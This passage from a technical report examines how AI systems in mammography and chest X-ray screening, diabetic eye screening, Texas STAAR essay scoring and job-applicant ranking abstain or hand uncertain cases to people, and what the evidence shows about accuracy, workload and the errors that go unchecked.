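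The system alone had lower sensitivity (the share of cancers found) and specificity (the share of cancer-free exams correctly read as normal) than a single radiologist. When it referred uncertain exams to the radiologist, sensitivity was 2.6 percentage points higher and specificity 1.0 point higher than for the radiologist alone, before rounding. The system cleared 63% of exams by itself.

The last two rows also test the second premise of the safety argument. When the system worked alone, its single cut-off lay between the two thresholds, so it gave the same answers on the confident exams in both arrangements. The whole gap between the rows, about 5 points in cancers and 3 in healthy women, therefore comes from the referred exams, which radiologists read better than the system did.

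That may not hold everywhere. *Optimizing AI-assisted decision-making in mammography screening* tested several arrangements, including the reverse one, in which an AI system made the final decision in uncertain cases. Every arrangement that used the AI improved performance. But the radiologists found only 54.8% of cancers unaided, which left a lot of room for improvement.

The thresholds can be set for different goals. With one pair, Leibig's system cleared 73.8% of exams. The system and radiologists together found 86.8% of cancers, about the same as a radiologist alone, and cleared 95.9% of healthy women, more than a radiologist alone. With a more cautious pair, the system cleared only 44.5% of exams. Together they then found 91.8% of cancers but cleared 92.6% of healthy women, slightly fewer than a radiologist alone.

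The only cancers in the data were those that double reading had found. If both readers missed a cancer, neither they nor the system were penalised for missing it, and the system got no credit for finding it.

The simulation also assumed that radiologists would accept every confident answer, right or wrong. This amounts to fully automating the confident exams, and it let the researchers leave human reactions out of the analysis. They argue that a radiologist who corrected a wrong answer could only improve the results. But a radiologist might also reject a correct answer, and the simulation could not show how often this would happen.

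Vara, the Berlin company that sells the system, funded the study, and four of the six authors listed it as an affiliation. The outside authors controlled the data and made the final decision to publish.

### The same system in German clinics

*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025), known as PRAIM, followed 461,818 women at 12 German screening sites between 2021 and 2023. Vara is again among the authors' affiliations.

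In PRAIM, radiologists still read every exam. In German screening, two radiologists read each woman's exam, and if either finds it suspicious, a group of radiologists meets to decide whether to recall her. Vara's tool put a "normal" tag on exams below the lower threshold. For exams above the upper threshold, it showed nothing unless the radiologist judged the exam normal, in which case an alert marked the suspicious area and prompted a second look. Exams in between got neither a tag nor an alert, so the tool abstained by withholding advice rather than by routing exams automatically, as in the simulation.

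The tool tagged 56.7% of exams as normal and found 1.5% suspicious enough for an alert, which left about 42% without advice. Vara had tuned the thresholds to produce rates of 60% and 1.5%. They stayed much closer to their targets than the cut-offs that Kelly and colleagues had to reset in London, although Vara updated its models three times during the study.

| Per 1,000 women | With the tool | Without it |
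|---|---|---|
| Cancers found, adjusted | 6.7 | 5.7 |
| Cancers found, unadjusted | 6.4 | 6.0 |
| Recalls, adjusted | 37.4 | 38.3 |
| Recalls, unadjusted | 44.5 | 38.4 |

The adjustment matters because radiologists chose for each exam whether to use the tool, and could see the "normal" tag before choosing. Some read the exams tagged "normal" with Vara's software and then switched to their usual software for the rest, partly because the usual software had better features for studying suspicious images. The group read with the tool therefore contained too many easy exams. Eisemann and colleagues had not expected this and had to change their analysis plan. For each exam, they estimated the chance that its radiologists would use the tool, given the exam's tag, and gave the most weight to exams that were about as likely to be read with the tool as without it.

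After this adjustment, detection was 17.6% higher with the tool (95% confidence interval 5.7% to 30.8%) and recall was about the same. In a check where the tool should have made no difference, the difference was only 0.8%, which is reassuring. However, the adjustment reversed the direction of the recall result and would not have been needed in a randomised trial.

More than half of the extra cancers were ductal carcinoma in situ, an early form. Radiologists found 1.4 of these per 1,000 women with the tool and 0.8 without it. They also found 5.2 invasive cancers per 1,000 with the tool and 4.8 without it, a difference that could be due to chance. Some early cancers would never have harmed the woman, so some of the extra detections may lead to overtreatment.

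### What the alerts and tags did

Radiologists using the tool saw an alert on 2,233 exams that they had just judged normal. They changed their minds on 1,077 (48%) of them, whereas the simulation had assumed they always would. These changes led to 541 recalls, 204 of which (38%) found cancer, compared with 14.5% of all recalls in the group. Nobody yet knows how many cancers were among the 1,156 alerts that radiologists rejected.

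Eisemann and colleagues write that the 204 cancers would otherwise have been missed. This probably overstates the benefit, because each exam had a second reader, whose suspicion alone would have sent it to the group meeting. Another design sends the alert to someone other than the reader who has just decided. In *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*, a British study, two or three senior readers reviewed every exam that the AI flagged for recall but the ordinary readers did not.

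The "normal" tags were also sometimes wrong, though less often. Radiologists using the tool found 20 cancers among 154,891 exams tagged as normal, or 13 per 100,000. Where neither radiologist used it, they found 25 cancers among 107,164 exams that the system had silently classified as normal, or 23 per 100,000. One explanation is automation bias, with the tag leading some radiologists to look less carefully. At the second rate, radiologists using the tool would have found about 36 cancers in the tagged exams, so the loss would be about 16, far fewer than the 204 found after alerts. But these numbers are small and unadjusted, and radiologists using the tool recalled slightly more women from the tagged exams (1.2% against 1.1%), which doesn't look like inattention.

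In Jabbour's experiment, clinicians may have taken a missing score as a sign that nothing was wrong. Here, by contrast, a German radiologist who sees no "normal" tag can infer that the system could not rule out cancer, which might make her more suspicious. If she then judges the exam normal and no alert appears, the missing alert is reassuring. The adjusted share of exams sent to a group meeting was almost the same with the tool (11.3%) as without it (11.1%), so any such effects were small or cancelled out.

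The median reading time was 16 seconds for tagged exams, 30 seconds for exams without advice and 99 seconds for those with an alert. Eisemann and colleagues could not time radiologists who worked without the tool. Easy images take less time anyway, so the difference doesn't show how much time the tag saved.

Eisemann and colleagues also calculated what would have happened if nobody had read the tagged exams. Reading would have fallen by 56.7% and recalls by 15%, and detection would still have been 16.7% higher than without the tool. The estimate removes the 20 cancers and the recalls that came from tagged exams, and assumes that radiologists would have read everything else exactly as they did. It also cannot include cancers that both the system and the radiologists missed. Those appear later as interval cancers, which are diagnosed between one screening and the next, and they planned to look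 for them over two to three years.

### Triage by risk

MASAI, a Swedish trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women, has results for interval cancers. Software called Transpara scored each exam from 1 to 10 for cancer risk. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* reports that one radiologist read exams scoring 1 to 9 and two read those scoring 10. The radiologists also saw the software's findings. In the comparison group, two radiologists read every exam without AI.

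| | With AI | Double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Healthy women cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson published these final results in January 2026 in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. The 12% fall in interval cancers could be chance, because the confidence interval runs from 35% lower to 18% higher. The trial set out to show that the rate with AI was no more than 20% higher, and the interval is just within that limit. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports a 44% reduction in screen reading and a 29% increase in cancers detected.

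MASAI provides stronger evidence than PRAIM, but it concerns triage by risk, and its software never abstained. Triage by risk gives the most human attention to the exams most likely to show cancer, including those the system is sure about, whereas abstention by uncertainty gives it to the exams the system is unsure about. In MASAI, two readers review an exam that is almost certainly cancer, while a system that abstains only when unsure would send the woman straight to recall.

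In screening, triage by uncertainty and triage by risk often choose the same exams. If uncertainty is the entropy of the system's probability of cancer, it rises with that probability up to 50%, and few exams should reach 50% when six women in 1,000 have cancer. The two rules differ more when the system is unsure for another reason. For example, an image from an unfamiliar scanner could get a low but unreliable risk score, and would then get the least attention under triage by risk.

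Triage by risk also fails to catch many of the cancers that screening misses. In Norwegian data, the version of Transpara used in MASAI assigned 87.1% of the cancers found at screening a score of 10, but only 45.0% of interval cancers. Under the MASAI rule, more than half of the women with interval cancers would have had one reader instead of two. But two readers in Norway had already missed those cancers, so a second reading might not have helped.

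Screening programmes can instead use risk scores to decide who gets another test. Hall (2026), in *Can AI Risk Prediction Optimize the Use of Supplemental MRI*, reports on women whose mammograms were negative but whom an AI system rated as high risk. The rate of "early detection failure" among those who had an extra MRI scan was less than a fifth of the rate among those who did not. The MRI gave new information that a person could not have got by re-reading the same mammogram.

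### Leaving low-risk mammograms unread

The Spanish AITIC trial went further than MASAI by testing a proposal that no radiologist should read low-risk exams. Allegretto's *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload* describes the results, published in March 2026. In the trial of 31,301 women, Transpara classified low-risk exams as normal, and two radiologists read the rest with its support. The radiologists' workload fell by 63.6%. Detection rose from 6.3 to 7.3 cancers per 1,000 women, and recalls rose from 4.8% to 5.5%, which is about seven extra recalls for each extra cancer.

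Every exam also had standard double reading, so no woman depended on the software alone, according to *New research examines autonomous AI reading of mammograms* by ScreenPoint Medical, which makes Transpara. AITIC is still a better test than PRAIM's calculation, because radiologists in the AI arrangement actually read a set of exams without the easy ones.

PRAIM's calculation predicted a 15% fall in recalls, but AITIC observed a rise of nearly 15%. Radiologists who know that the software has already removed the low-risk exams may be quicker to suspect the rest, and a calculation from old readings would miss this effect. The tools also differed, since Vara's alerted radiologists only after they had decided and gave no advice on many exams, while the Spanish radiologists had AI support on every exam they read. The type of image seems to matter too. Detection and recalls rose with ordinary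 mammograms but stayed stable with tomosynthesis, which builds a three-dimensional picture of the breast.

The number of exams that go unread can depend more on staffing than on safety. The review *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening* lists a simulation in which researchers chose the cut-off in advance to exclude about half of all exams. This is the fixed-coverage rule, which does not limit how many cancers the excluded half contains.

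England is testing an arrangement without abstention. The EDITH trial is testing whether software can replace the second human reader (Yesil, *AI Replaces Second Mammogram Readers in UK Trial*, 2026). It will cost £10 million and involve nearly 700,000 women over three years, according to CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026). In *'Real potential but not a quick fix'*, the Royal College of Radiologists welcomes the trial but warns that it will not remove the immediate need for more radiologists.

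### Chest X-rays that no radiologist reads

Some chest X-ray systems route cases automatically using a single threshold. They report an X-ray as normal when they are confident that it is, and pass all others to a radiologist. Vasilev, Bazhin and colleagues (2026) reviewed 11 studies of such systems, covering 12 datasets, in *Autonomous chest x-ray image classification, capabilities and prospects*.

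The systems handled between 15.0% and 99.8% of X-rays without a radiologist. The review's average of 42.3% is an unweighted mean of the 12 figures, so a dataset of 810 X-rays counts as much as one of 1.3 million. Pooled sensitivity was 97.8%, so the systems passed nearly all abnormal X-rays to a radiologist. Pooled specificity was 94.8%, but its confidence interval ran from 53.0% to 99.7%, too wide for a hospital to predict how much work the systems would save.

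The table shows the three largest studies and one of hospital patients. The third column is derived from the review's counts.

| Study | X-rays cleared by the system | Abnormal X-rays per 1,000 cleared | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russia, general population | 54.8% | 0.9 | 99.9% |
| United Arab Emirates, visa screening | 71.5% | 0.8 | 96.2% |
| India, general population | 99.8% | 1.0 | 66.7% |
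| Netherlands, hospital patients | 53.0% | 20 | 92.0% |

Selective risk, in the third column, is almost the same in the three large studies. Yet the Indian system cleared a third of all abnormal X-rays, 1,011 out of 3,033. Selective risk barely reflects these misses because so few of the X-rays were abnormal. A system that called every X-ray normal would have made only three errors per 1,000. A hospital that certified a cut-off on selective risk alone could therefore approve a system that misses most disease, so it also needs to set a minimum sensitivity.

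The Russian study, led by the review's first author, is the only large one done in real working conditions, but some of its figures may be unreliable. The review counts all 260,058 X-rays that the system passed to radiologists as abnormal. That would mean 45% of people in a preventive programme had abnormal X-rays, while the review gives the usual share as between 1% and 20%. If many of those X-rays were normal, the specificity of 100% is wrong and the sensitivity is too high. The count of errors among cleared X-rays, 290 in 315,491, does not depend on how the X-rays passed to radiologists were classified.

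The evidence Vasilev and colleagues collected is weaker than their conclusion that these systems are ready for clinical use. They rated five of the 11 studies as having a high risk of bias, including the Indian and Emirati ones, and only two studies followed X-rays as they came in.

### The British debate

The United Kingdom has about 30% fewer radiologists than it needs, and an estimated 330,000 X-rays there have waited more than 30 days for a report. Nash, Vaz and colleagues (2026) cite these figures in *Autonomous reporting of 'normal' chest X-rays by artificial intelligence*, a cautious case for letting AI report normal chest X-rays. The company Oxipit already has a European CE mark for a product that does this, the first of its kind. But British rules on medical radiation require a human to sign off each report, so hospitals are not allowed to use such a product autonomously, even if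 it is cleared as a device.

Requiring a signature ensures that a person is involved, but not that they look for long. PRAIM's radiologists spent a median of 16 seconds on exams tagged as normal. They still found 20 cancers in those exams, so even a quick look has some value, and a hospital that stops doing it should know roughly how much benefit it is losing.

Nash and colleagues point out that there is no agreed definition of a "normal" chest X-ray. An old patient's X-ray may show harmless changes that would be worrying in a young patient, and an X-ray taken after surgery may show changes that doctors expect. A looser definition lets the system clear more X-rays but also leaves more findings unreported. Even a correct automatic report of "normal" may not be enough, because it may not take the patient's history into account. A lifelong smoker with a cough and weight loss may need a CT scan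 whatever the X-ray shows.

Setting thresholds for safety also limits how much work the system saves. Studies that set thresholds for autonomous use report sensitivities above 99%, but specificities of only 28% to 67%. At 28%, radiologists would still have to read nearly three-quarters of the normal X-rays. They would also receive many false alarms, which could influence their readings.

Nash and colleagues want radiologists to check a random sample of the cleared X-rays. They also want agreement on who is responsible for a missed diagnosis, since some people would blame the manufacturer and others the hospital. Patients are not yet convinced about autonomous AI. In a survey that Nash and colleagues cite, 80% of respondents supported AI in radiology but only 5% supported autonomous AI.

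### Unreadable photographs of the eye

Regulators have gone further with diabetic retinopathy, in which diabetes damages the blood vessels at the back of the eye and can cause blindness. *Active Learning Under Expert-Budget Constraints* (Kim, Chang and colleagues, 2026) summarises the trial of IDx-DR, now called LumineticsCore, which reads photographs of the retina in primary-care offices. In 900 patients, the system had a sensitivity of 87.2% and a specificity of 90.7%. The trial led the US Food and Drug Administration to authorise IDx-DR as the first AI system to make a diagnosis without a clinician's interpretation. Another system, EyeArt, has a CE mark and detected 95.7% of the retinopathy that needed referral in 30,405 English screening episodes.

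Autonomy is easier to accept here, perhaps partly because the alternative is often no examination. In Korea, for example, only about half of eligible patients get early screening on schedule. A system with 87.2% sensitivity would be a poor replacement for a specialist, but it is much better than no examination.

IDx-DR could grade the photographs of 96.1% of patients and abstained on the rest because the images were too poor. Those patients need a new image, as with a blurred mammogram, and staff often use drops to widen the pupil before taking it. If that also fails, an eye specialist has to examine the patient directly.

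When an eye screening system gives no result because a photograph is unreadable, the effect on safety depends on whether the patient then sees a specialist. In an invented example, 200 screened patients have disease that needs treatment, and 12 of them have unreadable photographs. With a sensitivity of 87.2%, the system detects 164 of the other 188. If all 12 see a specialist who recognises the disease, the programme detects 176 of the 200, or 88%. If none of them do, it detects 82%. The system's sensitivity is the same in both cases because it is calculated only from patients who got a result.

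Patients with unreadable photographs may also be at higher risk than average, because cataracts can blur the photograph and are more common in older people and in people with diabetes. An autonomous system is supposed to make a second appointment unnecessary. Kim and colleagues cite a randomised trial in which autonomous AI raised the share of young people with diabetes who completed screening to 100%. Patients whose photographs can't be read lose that advantage and have to rely on an ordinary referral.

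Readable photographs can be uncertain too, and there a specialist may help. Kim and colleagues describe a system at Stanford in which specialists reviewed the AI's readings, with a sensitivity of 95.5% and a specificity of 98.2%. They also warn that expert graders tend to disagree on images for which a model's reading is uncertain. The same answer can count as correct or as an error depending on which expert sets the standard. A hospital that compares its system with one ophthalmologist on those photographs may be measuring that doctor's habits as much as the system's mistakes. It would need several graders to estimate either error rate.

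## Education: scoring essays and exam answers

Several US states have used computers to score written exam answers for years. Developers train a model on answers that people have already marked, so that it predicts the mark a person would give. Texas uses this method for the State of Texas Assessments of Academic Readiness (STAAR), which pupils take from third grade, around age eight. Its scoring engine marks most written answers alone and sends the rest to people, making it a large working example of automatic routing.

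Texas introduced the engine in December 2023, after redesigning the tests to include six to seven times as many written answers. The Texas Tribune (2024) reported that the state hired about 6,000 temporary markers in 2023 and expected to need fewer than 2,000 the next year. State officials estimate that marking everything by hand would cost another $15 million to $20 million a year.

The engine measures grammar, spelling, sentence variety and features related to an answer's meaning. On an essay, each of two human markers can give up to 3 points for ideas and 2 for conventions such as grammar, for a total of 10. The engine uses one model to predict the first marker's scores and another to predict the second's. Suppose each model gives a 50% probability to a conventions score of 1 and 50% to a score of 2. The combined conventions score then has a 25% chance of being 2, a 50% chance of being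 3 and a 25% chance of being 4. The engine picks 3 because it is the most likely, but it has a 50% chance of being wrong.

Another model estimates confidence by using patterns in these outputs to predict whether the engine's score will match the final human score. According to the Texas Education Agency's *Scoring Process for STAAR Constructed Responses* (2023), low-confidence answers are often on the border between two scores, so this check mainly detects ambiguity. State officials distinguish the engine from generative AI such as ChatGPT, and its results don't show how well a language model would choose which essays to hand to human scorers.

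### Which answers go to people

The Texas Education Agency's *Texas STAAR RLA Spring 2024 Administration* covers 9.69 million answers from the reading and language arts tests. The last two rows below are derived from its figures.

| What happened to the answer | Short answers | Essays |
|---|---|---|
| To a person, at random | 9.8% | 9.0% |
| To a person, for unusual features | 1.6% | 3.7% |
| To a person, for low confidence | 16.3% | 16.5% |
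| Automatic zero | 1.8% | 10.0% |
| Ordinary score from the engine | 70.4% | 60.8% |

For each question, the engine hands answers below the 10th percentile of confidence to human scorers, which is a fixed-coverage rule. The state handed over more than 10% of answers because it used two versions of the engine, one trained on earlier tests and one retrained on that spring's answers, and handed over any answer that either version flagged.

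The human score is final, and markers don't see the engine's score, which protects them from automation bias. If the randomly selected and low-confidence answers go into the same queue, more than a third of what ordinary markers read is a normal mix of answers. This could help them remember what a typical answer looks like.

Answers with unusual features go to expert markers. A novelty check flagged about 65,000 answers because they contained words missing from the training answers. Experts gave zero to at least 97% of the flagged answers to each question. The agency has considered no longer sending these answers to experts, which would save a lot of expert time. But about 3% of the 1,868 third-grade essays flagged this way earned points for ideas, and those pupils would lose their points if flagged essays automatically got zero. Another check flags essays whose scores look odd for their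 length or differ between the two models. The essays it flagged were of every quality.

### Agreement on low-confidence answers

The state checks the engine against human scores on the random sample. On short answers, the rate of exact agreement between the engine and a human must be at most 5.25 percentage points lower than between two humans. The table gives averages across questions. The essay figures are derived, and they compare the separate scores for ideas and conventions, not the total.

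| Exact agreement | Random sample | Low-confidence answers |
|---|---|---|
| Short answers, engine and human | 87.1% | 72.5% |
| Short answers, two humans | 84.8% | 78.9% |
| Essays, engine and human | 68.5% | 53.8% |
| Essays, two humans | 66.5% | 54.9% |

We can use these figures to estimate the trade-off between coverage and error on short answers, counting any disagreement with the human score as an error. If the engine decided everything, its error rate would be 12.9%. About 19% of the answers it could score had low confidence, and handing those over leaves an error rate of roughly 9.5% on the rest. The low-confidence answers contain about two-fifths of the disagreements, about twice as many as a random selection of the same size would, but most disagreements are still on answers the engine keeps.

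### When markers disagree

A scoring engine can disagree with a human marker and still be right. Suppose 70% of trained markers would give an answer 2 points and 30% would give it 1. Two markers picked at random would agree 0.7² + 0.3² = 58% of the time, while an engine that always gives the more common score would agree with a random marker 70% of the time. If the right score is the one most markers would give, handing such answers to a single marker would make the scoring worse, because the marker would be wrong 30% of the time and the engine would always be right.

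This may be why, on the random sample, the engine's scores match human scores slightly more often than human scores match each other. The comparison also favours the engine a little, because its short-answer scores are checked against final scores, some of which an expert had corrected.

We can test deferral with the same reasoning. An engine that always gave each answer the score markers would most often give it would agree with markers at least as often as they agree with one another. On low-confidence short answers, the actual engine agrees with markers 72.5% of the time, while markers agree with one another 78.9% of the time, so the engine must often miss the most common score. This is decent evidence that people are the better judges of those answers, but the pattern varies by question. On two of the 16 short-answer questions, the engine matched people at least as well as they matched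 each other, while on one tenth-grade question it was 17 points worse. The state could move marking time from the first two questions to the third.

On low-confidence essays, the engine behaves much like another human marker, so sending one of these essays to a single person would do little good by this measure. Texas gives each routed essay to two markers, plus an expert if they are more than a point apart on either ideas or conventions, which should be more reliable than one reading. To measure the improvement, the state would need to give the same essays to two separate pairs of markers and see how often the pairs' totals matched.

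The Texas Education Agency notes that the engine was retrained that spring mostly on answers on which two markers had agreed. The confidence model was trained on the same batch, which contained few of the borderline answers it was supposed to detect. The effect on scoring seems small, since agreement on short answers was 87.8% on held-out answers from that batch and 87.1% on the full random sample.

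### Low scores that nobody checks

Suppose a pupil writes a good essay in an unusual style, and the engine gives it 2 out of 10 with high confidence. The low-confidence rule won't flag the essay. It has about a one in ten chance of being included in the random sample, in which case the human score replaces the engine's.

Random re-marking corrects few scores like this, but it measures how common they are because it selects answers regardless of confidence. In one spring, Texas got more than 926,000 human scores this way.

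Those scores help to settle a complaint that superintendents made in 2024 about the number of zeros. Stephanie Elizalde of the Dallas district told NBC DFW that 45% to 50% of pupils were getting them, depending on the grade. On the random sample, human markers gave zero for ideas more often than the engine did in all eight grades. In fifth grade, human markers gave it to 47% of essays and the engine to 38%. But in some grades the engine gave full marks less often. In third grade, it gave full marks for conventions to 9% of essays, while human markers gave them to 16%, so a strong young writer could well have lost points.

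The random sample doesn't include essays that the engine automatically scores as zero, and no person sees them unless someone asks for a review. The engine gives an essay zero if it has eight words or fewer, if at least 80% of it matches the passage or the question, or if it is mostly in Spanish, among other reasons. (People mark all answers on the Spanish version of the test.) About 320,000 essays received automatic zeros, including nearly 16% of all third-grade essays.

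Most of the answers given automatic zeros probably deserved them, and the state chose the rules after studying the previous year's answers. But a rule based on word counts or copied text has no confidence score, so it can't abstain on exceptions. The rules may also affect some groups more than others. In every grade, economically disadvantaged pupils wrote a slightly smaller share of the essays left after flagged ones were removed than of the answers to the two-point reading question (57% against 59% in third grade). Having people mark a random thousand of the automatic zeros each year would be cheap and would give an estimate of how many were wrong.

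### Appeals

School districts can ask for a person to re-mark an answer. Menchaca (2026), in *STAAR rescoring requests from Texas schools triple in one year*, reports that requests on the reading tests rose from 2,758 in spring 2024 to 21,620 in 2025 and 64,489 in 2026. In 2026, more than 13,300 requests (about 21%) led to a higher score.

State officials point out that rescoring changed the scores of under 0.5% of all written answers, a figure given in San Angelo LIVE!'s *STAAR Rescoring Requests Spike After Schools Question Computer Grading* (2026). This is weak evidence that the original scores were accurate, because hardly any answers were rescored. About 3.2 million pupils took the tests. If each wrote three answers, as in 2024, then even raising the score of every answer submitted for rescoring would have changed only 0.7% of all scores.

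The districts' figures are also hard to interpret. The Longview News-Journal's *Dallas ISD asked for rescore of thousands of STAAR tests* (2025) reports that 35% of the 5,420 tests Dallas submitted in 2025 came back with higher scores. But districts choose the tests most likely to gain, and a review can't lower a score. Two people disagree on about 15% of short answers, so a second marking of a random sample would raise about 8% of them even if people did all the marking. The share would be higher for essays, where people disagree more.

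A Texas court rejected the districts' case against computer scoring in July 2025. Its chief justice, Scott Brister, wrote that a changed score shows that the engine and a person disagreed, "but not necessarily which one was 'right'". The 2026 results support this caution. People had given the original score in 42% of the cases where the score rose, although they had marked only 28% of answers in 2024. People get the harder answers, so this doesn't mean that they mark worse than the engine, but it does mean that a score can still be doubtful after deferral.

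In 2025, 85% of the roughly 450 third-grade tests that Dallas submitted for rescoring received higher scores, and nearly 40% of the pupils gained at least 4 points out of 10. Statewide, about 70% of third-grade rescoring requests led to a higher score. Ordinary disagreement between markers rarely produces gains of 4 points or more, so something may have gone wrong with that year's scoring. The latest scoring study listed in the Texas Education Agency's *Technical Digest* covers spring 2024. Breaking down the raised scores by whether the original was a high-confidence engine score, an automatic zero or a human marker's score would help to find any fault.

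Appeals can catch confident errors, but only for pupils whose parents or district request them. A request costs $50 if the score stays the same. Ben Jones, the principal of a Dallas high school where most pupils come from low-income families, told the newspaper that parents there were unlikely to risk the money. His district paid instead, and seven of the 59 pupils whose tests it submitted went from failing to passing. The Fort Worth Star-Telegram cites a report that the Arlington district spent over $200,000 to have more than 4,000 tests re-marked, an amount a poorer district might not be able to afford.

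The state can also review answers without waiting for a request. Menchaca (2026), in *11 Texas districts, campuses to see A-F ratings increase*, describes an annual check in which experts gave about 27,200 pupils extra credit for brief typed answers, such as a word or a number, none of which the essay engine had scored. The number of pupils who gained credit was about twice the number of scores that the 2026 appeals raised, and no school had to pay for the check.

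### Re-marking near a pass mark

Since December 2025, Texas has automatically had people re-mark essays by pupils who are within one point of the next performance level (Texas Education Agency, 2026). The state legislature has made this compulsory for the tests that replace STAAR in the 2027–28 school year, according to the agency's *House Bill 8 Frequently Asked Questions* (2026). Schools pay nothing for the re-marking.

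This rule selects essays by how much a different score would matter, regardless of how sure the engine is. It can therefore correct a confident error without a parent or district having to risk money. But it works only for small errors. If a pupil should just have passed, a person will re-mark the essay when the engine's score is one point too low, but not when it is four points too low, because the score is then too far below the pass mark for the rule to apply. A wider margin would catch more of these errors but would require more markers.

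The rule is also one-sided, because pupils who pass by one lucky point don't get a second marking. That seems reasonable when failing can mean remedial classes. It makes less sense for rating schools, because the rule pushes pass rates up slightly even when the original scores are right on average.

Human marking takes time, and the new law requires the state to report results within two business days of the end of each testing window. To leave time for marking, pupils will write their essays in the first half of April and take the rest of the test in May.

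## Employment: ranking and screening job applicants

An applicant's place on a shortlist depends on who else applied. A hiring system might have high confidence that a nurse is well qualified but low confidence that she is better than another nurse applying for the same post. A system that ranks applicants therefore has to abstain on comparisons between pairs of applicants. Some screening questions have yes-or-no answers, such as whether an applicant holds a required licence, and the rules for classifiers cover those.

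### Abstaining on pairs

*Bounded-Abstention Pairwise Learning to Rank* (Ferrara, Pugnana and colleagues, 2026) extends the fixed-coverage rule from single cases to pairs. Its method, BALToR, starts from a finished ranker, f. Given two applicants for the same job, x and x′, the ranker returns 1 if the first is better, −1 if the second is better and 0 if they are tied. In practice it scores each applicant and compares the scores, so 1,000 applicants require 1,000 scores instead of 499,500 separate judgements. Scoring also keeps the order consistent, because if Ana scores above Ben and Ben above Cleo, Ana must score above Cleo.

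Coverage and selective risk have the same formulas as for single cases, with a pair of applicants in place of each case. Coverage is now the share of pairs the system orders by itself:

pairwise coverage φ = E[g(X, X′)]

The expected loss on one particular pair is its conditional risk. With Y for the true order and ℓ for the loss,

conditional risk r(x, x′) = Σ_y ℓ(f(x, x′), y) · P(Y = y | x, x′)

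If every wrong answer costs 1, this is simply the probability that the system has the pair in the wrong order.

The employer sets a minimum coverage, ω (the paper calls it c), and wants the lowest selective risk at that coverage. Ferrara and colleagues prove that the best rule depends on β, the ω-th quantile of conditional risk:

- if r(x, x′) < β, give the answer
- if r(x, x′) > β, abstain
- if r(x, x′) = β, give the answer with probability (ω − P(r < β)) / P(r = β)

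The proof assumes that the loss is the same whichever applicant is listed first, which also ensures that the system treats "Ana or Ben" and "Ben or Ana" alike.

The algorithm works from estimates of conditional risk.

1. Take the finished ranker, a target coverage and a set of held-out pairs. The pairs don't need known answers.
2. Convert the scores into three probabilities for each pair: first better, second better and tied.
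3. Estimate each pair's risk from those probabilities.
4. Find the cut-off that a share ω of the estimated risks fall below.
5. On a new pair, give the answer if the estimated risk is below the cut-off. Otherwise, abstain.

For step 2, one option is the Bradley–Terry model. If the two applicants' scores are s and s′,

P(first is better) = e^s / (e^s + θe^s′)

P(second is better) = e^s′ / (e^s′ + θe^s)

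and a tie gets the remaining probability. A higher θ makes ties more likely, and θ = 1 rules them out. The other option, the Thurstone–Mosteller model, uses a bell curve instead.

Step 4 uses no right answers, so it controls the recruiters' workload but does not guarantee any limit on errors. Coverage is also averaged over all pairs for all jobs, so a job with many similar applicants could leave recruiters with far more comparisons than planned.

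### Tests on search results

Ferrara and colleagues tested BALToR on four standard ranking datasets, none of them about hiring. Three contain web pages that assessors had graded for relevance to a search query. One of these three has more than 30,000 queries from Microsoft's Bing. The fourth dataset contains medical articles for 106 queries. The researchers set target coverage at seven levels from 99% to 70%, and compared BALToR with a system that abstained on random pairs.

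When BALToR estimated risk from confidence, or from the gap between the two highest probabilities, its accuracy on the pairs it answered rose as it abstained more. When it abstained at random, accuracy stayed about the same. The share of pairs it answered (its coverage) was within about 0.2 percentage points of the target, and the mix of answers (first better, second better, tied) barely changed as it abstained more.

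Entropy did badly, and with the Bradley–Terry model it was worse than abstaining at random. With two possible answers, entropy and confidence put cases in the same order, but with three the orders can differ. A pair with probabilities of 55%, 22.5% and 22.5% has higher entropy than one with 50%, 50% and 0%, so an entropy rule would hand it over first even though the system is less likely to be wrong about it.

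Web search resembles hiring in that each query has its own list of items to rank. But an assessor can grade a page's relevance by reading it, while an employer learns how good an applicant is only after hiring her, and never learns this about the people it rejected. Ties were also very common in these data, at about 72% of answered pairs in one dataset, because the assessors used only a few grades. The tests show that BALToR can find the comparisons a ranker is likely to get wrong. Ferrara and colleagues acknowledge that the method also assumes a recruiter would get those comparisons right, which the tests don't show.

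### Four candidates and two questions

Suppose Ana, Ben, Cleo and Dan apply for a post, and the employer will interview two of them. The system gives each applicant a score s, and e^s is 8 for Ana, 6 for Ben, 5 for Cleo and 2 for Dan. With no ties allowed, the probability that Ana ranks above Ben is 8/(8 + 6), or 57%.

| Comparison | System prefers | Probability | Estimated risk |
|---|---|---|---|
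| Ana and Dan | Ana | 80% | 20% |
| Ben and Dan | Ben | 75% | 25% |
| Cleo and Dan | Cleo | 71% | 29% |
| Ana and Cleo | Ana | 62% | 38% |
| Ana and Ben | Ana | 57% | 43% |
| Ben and Cleo | Ben | 55% | 45% |

At two-thirds coverage, the system keeps the first four comparisons and asks a recruiter about the last two, which she can answer in four ways.

| Ana or Ben? | Ben or Cleo? | Resulting order | Interviewed |
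|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Ben | Ana, Ben, Cleo, Dan | Ana and Ben |
| Ben | Ben | Ben, Ana, Cleo, Dan | Ana and Ben |
| Ana | Cleo | Ana, Cleo, Ben, Dan | Ana and Cleo |
| Ben | Cleo | None | Unclear |

When the answers are consistent, only the second question affects who gets an interview, because it compares the last person on the shortlist with the highest-ranked person left off it. In the final row, the recruiter prefers Cleo to Ben and Ben to Ana, but the system has already ranked Ana above Cleo, so no order fits all three judgements. Dropping any one judgement makes a consistent order possible, but each choice leaves a different applicant without an interview.

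The algorithm selects pairs and has no step for resolving such a contradiction. One could drop the least certain machine judgement, which here is the system's 62% preference for Ana over Cleo, and interview Cleo and Ben. But that assumes the recruiter's answers are right. It might be safer to show her all three applicants together whenever two doubtful comparisons share a person.

### A price for abstaining or a fixed budget

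Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2023), in *Ranking with Abstention*, charge a price for each abstention instead. Their system abstains when two items have similar features, and the loss on a pair is

1{wrong order} · 1{‖x − x′‖ > γ} + c · 1{‖x − x′‖ ≤ γ}

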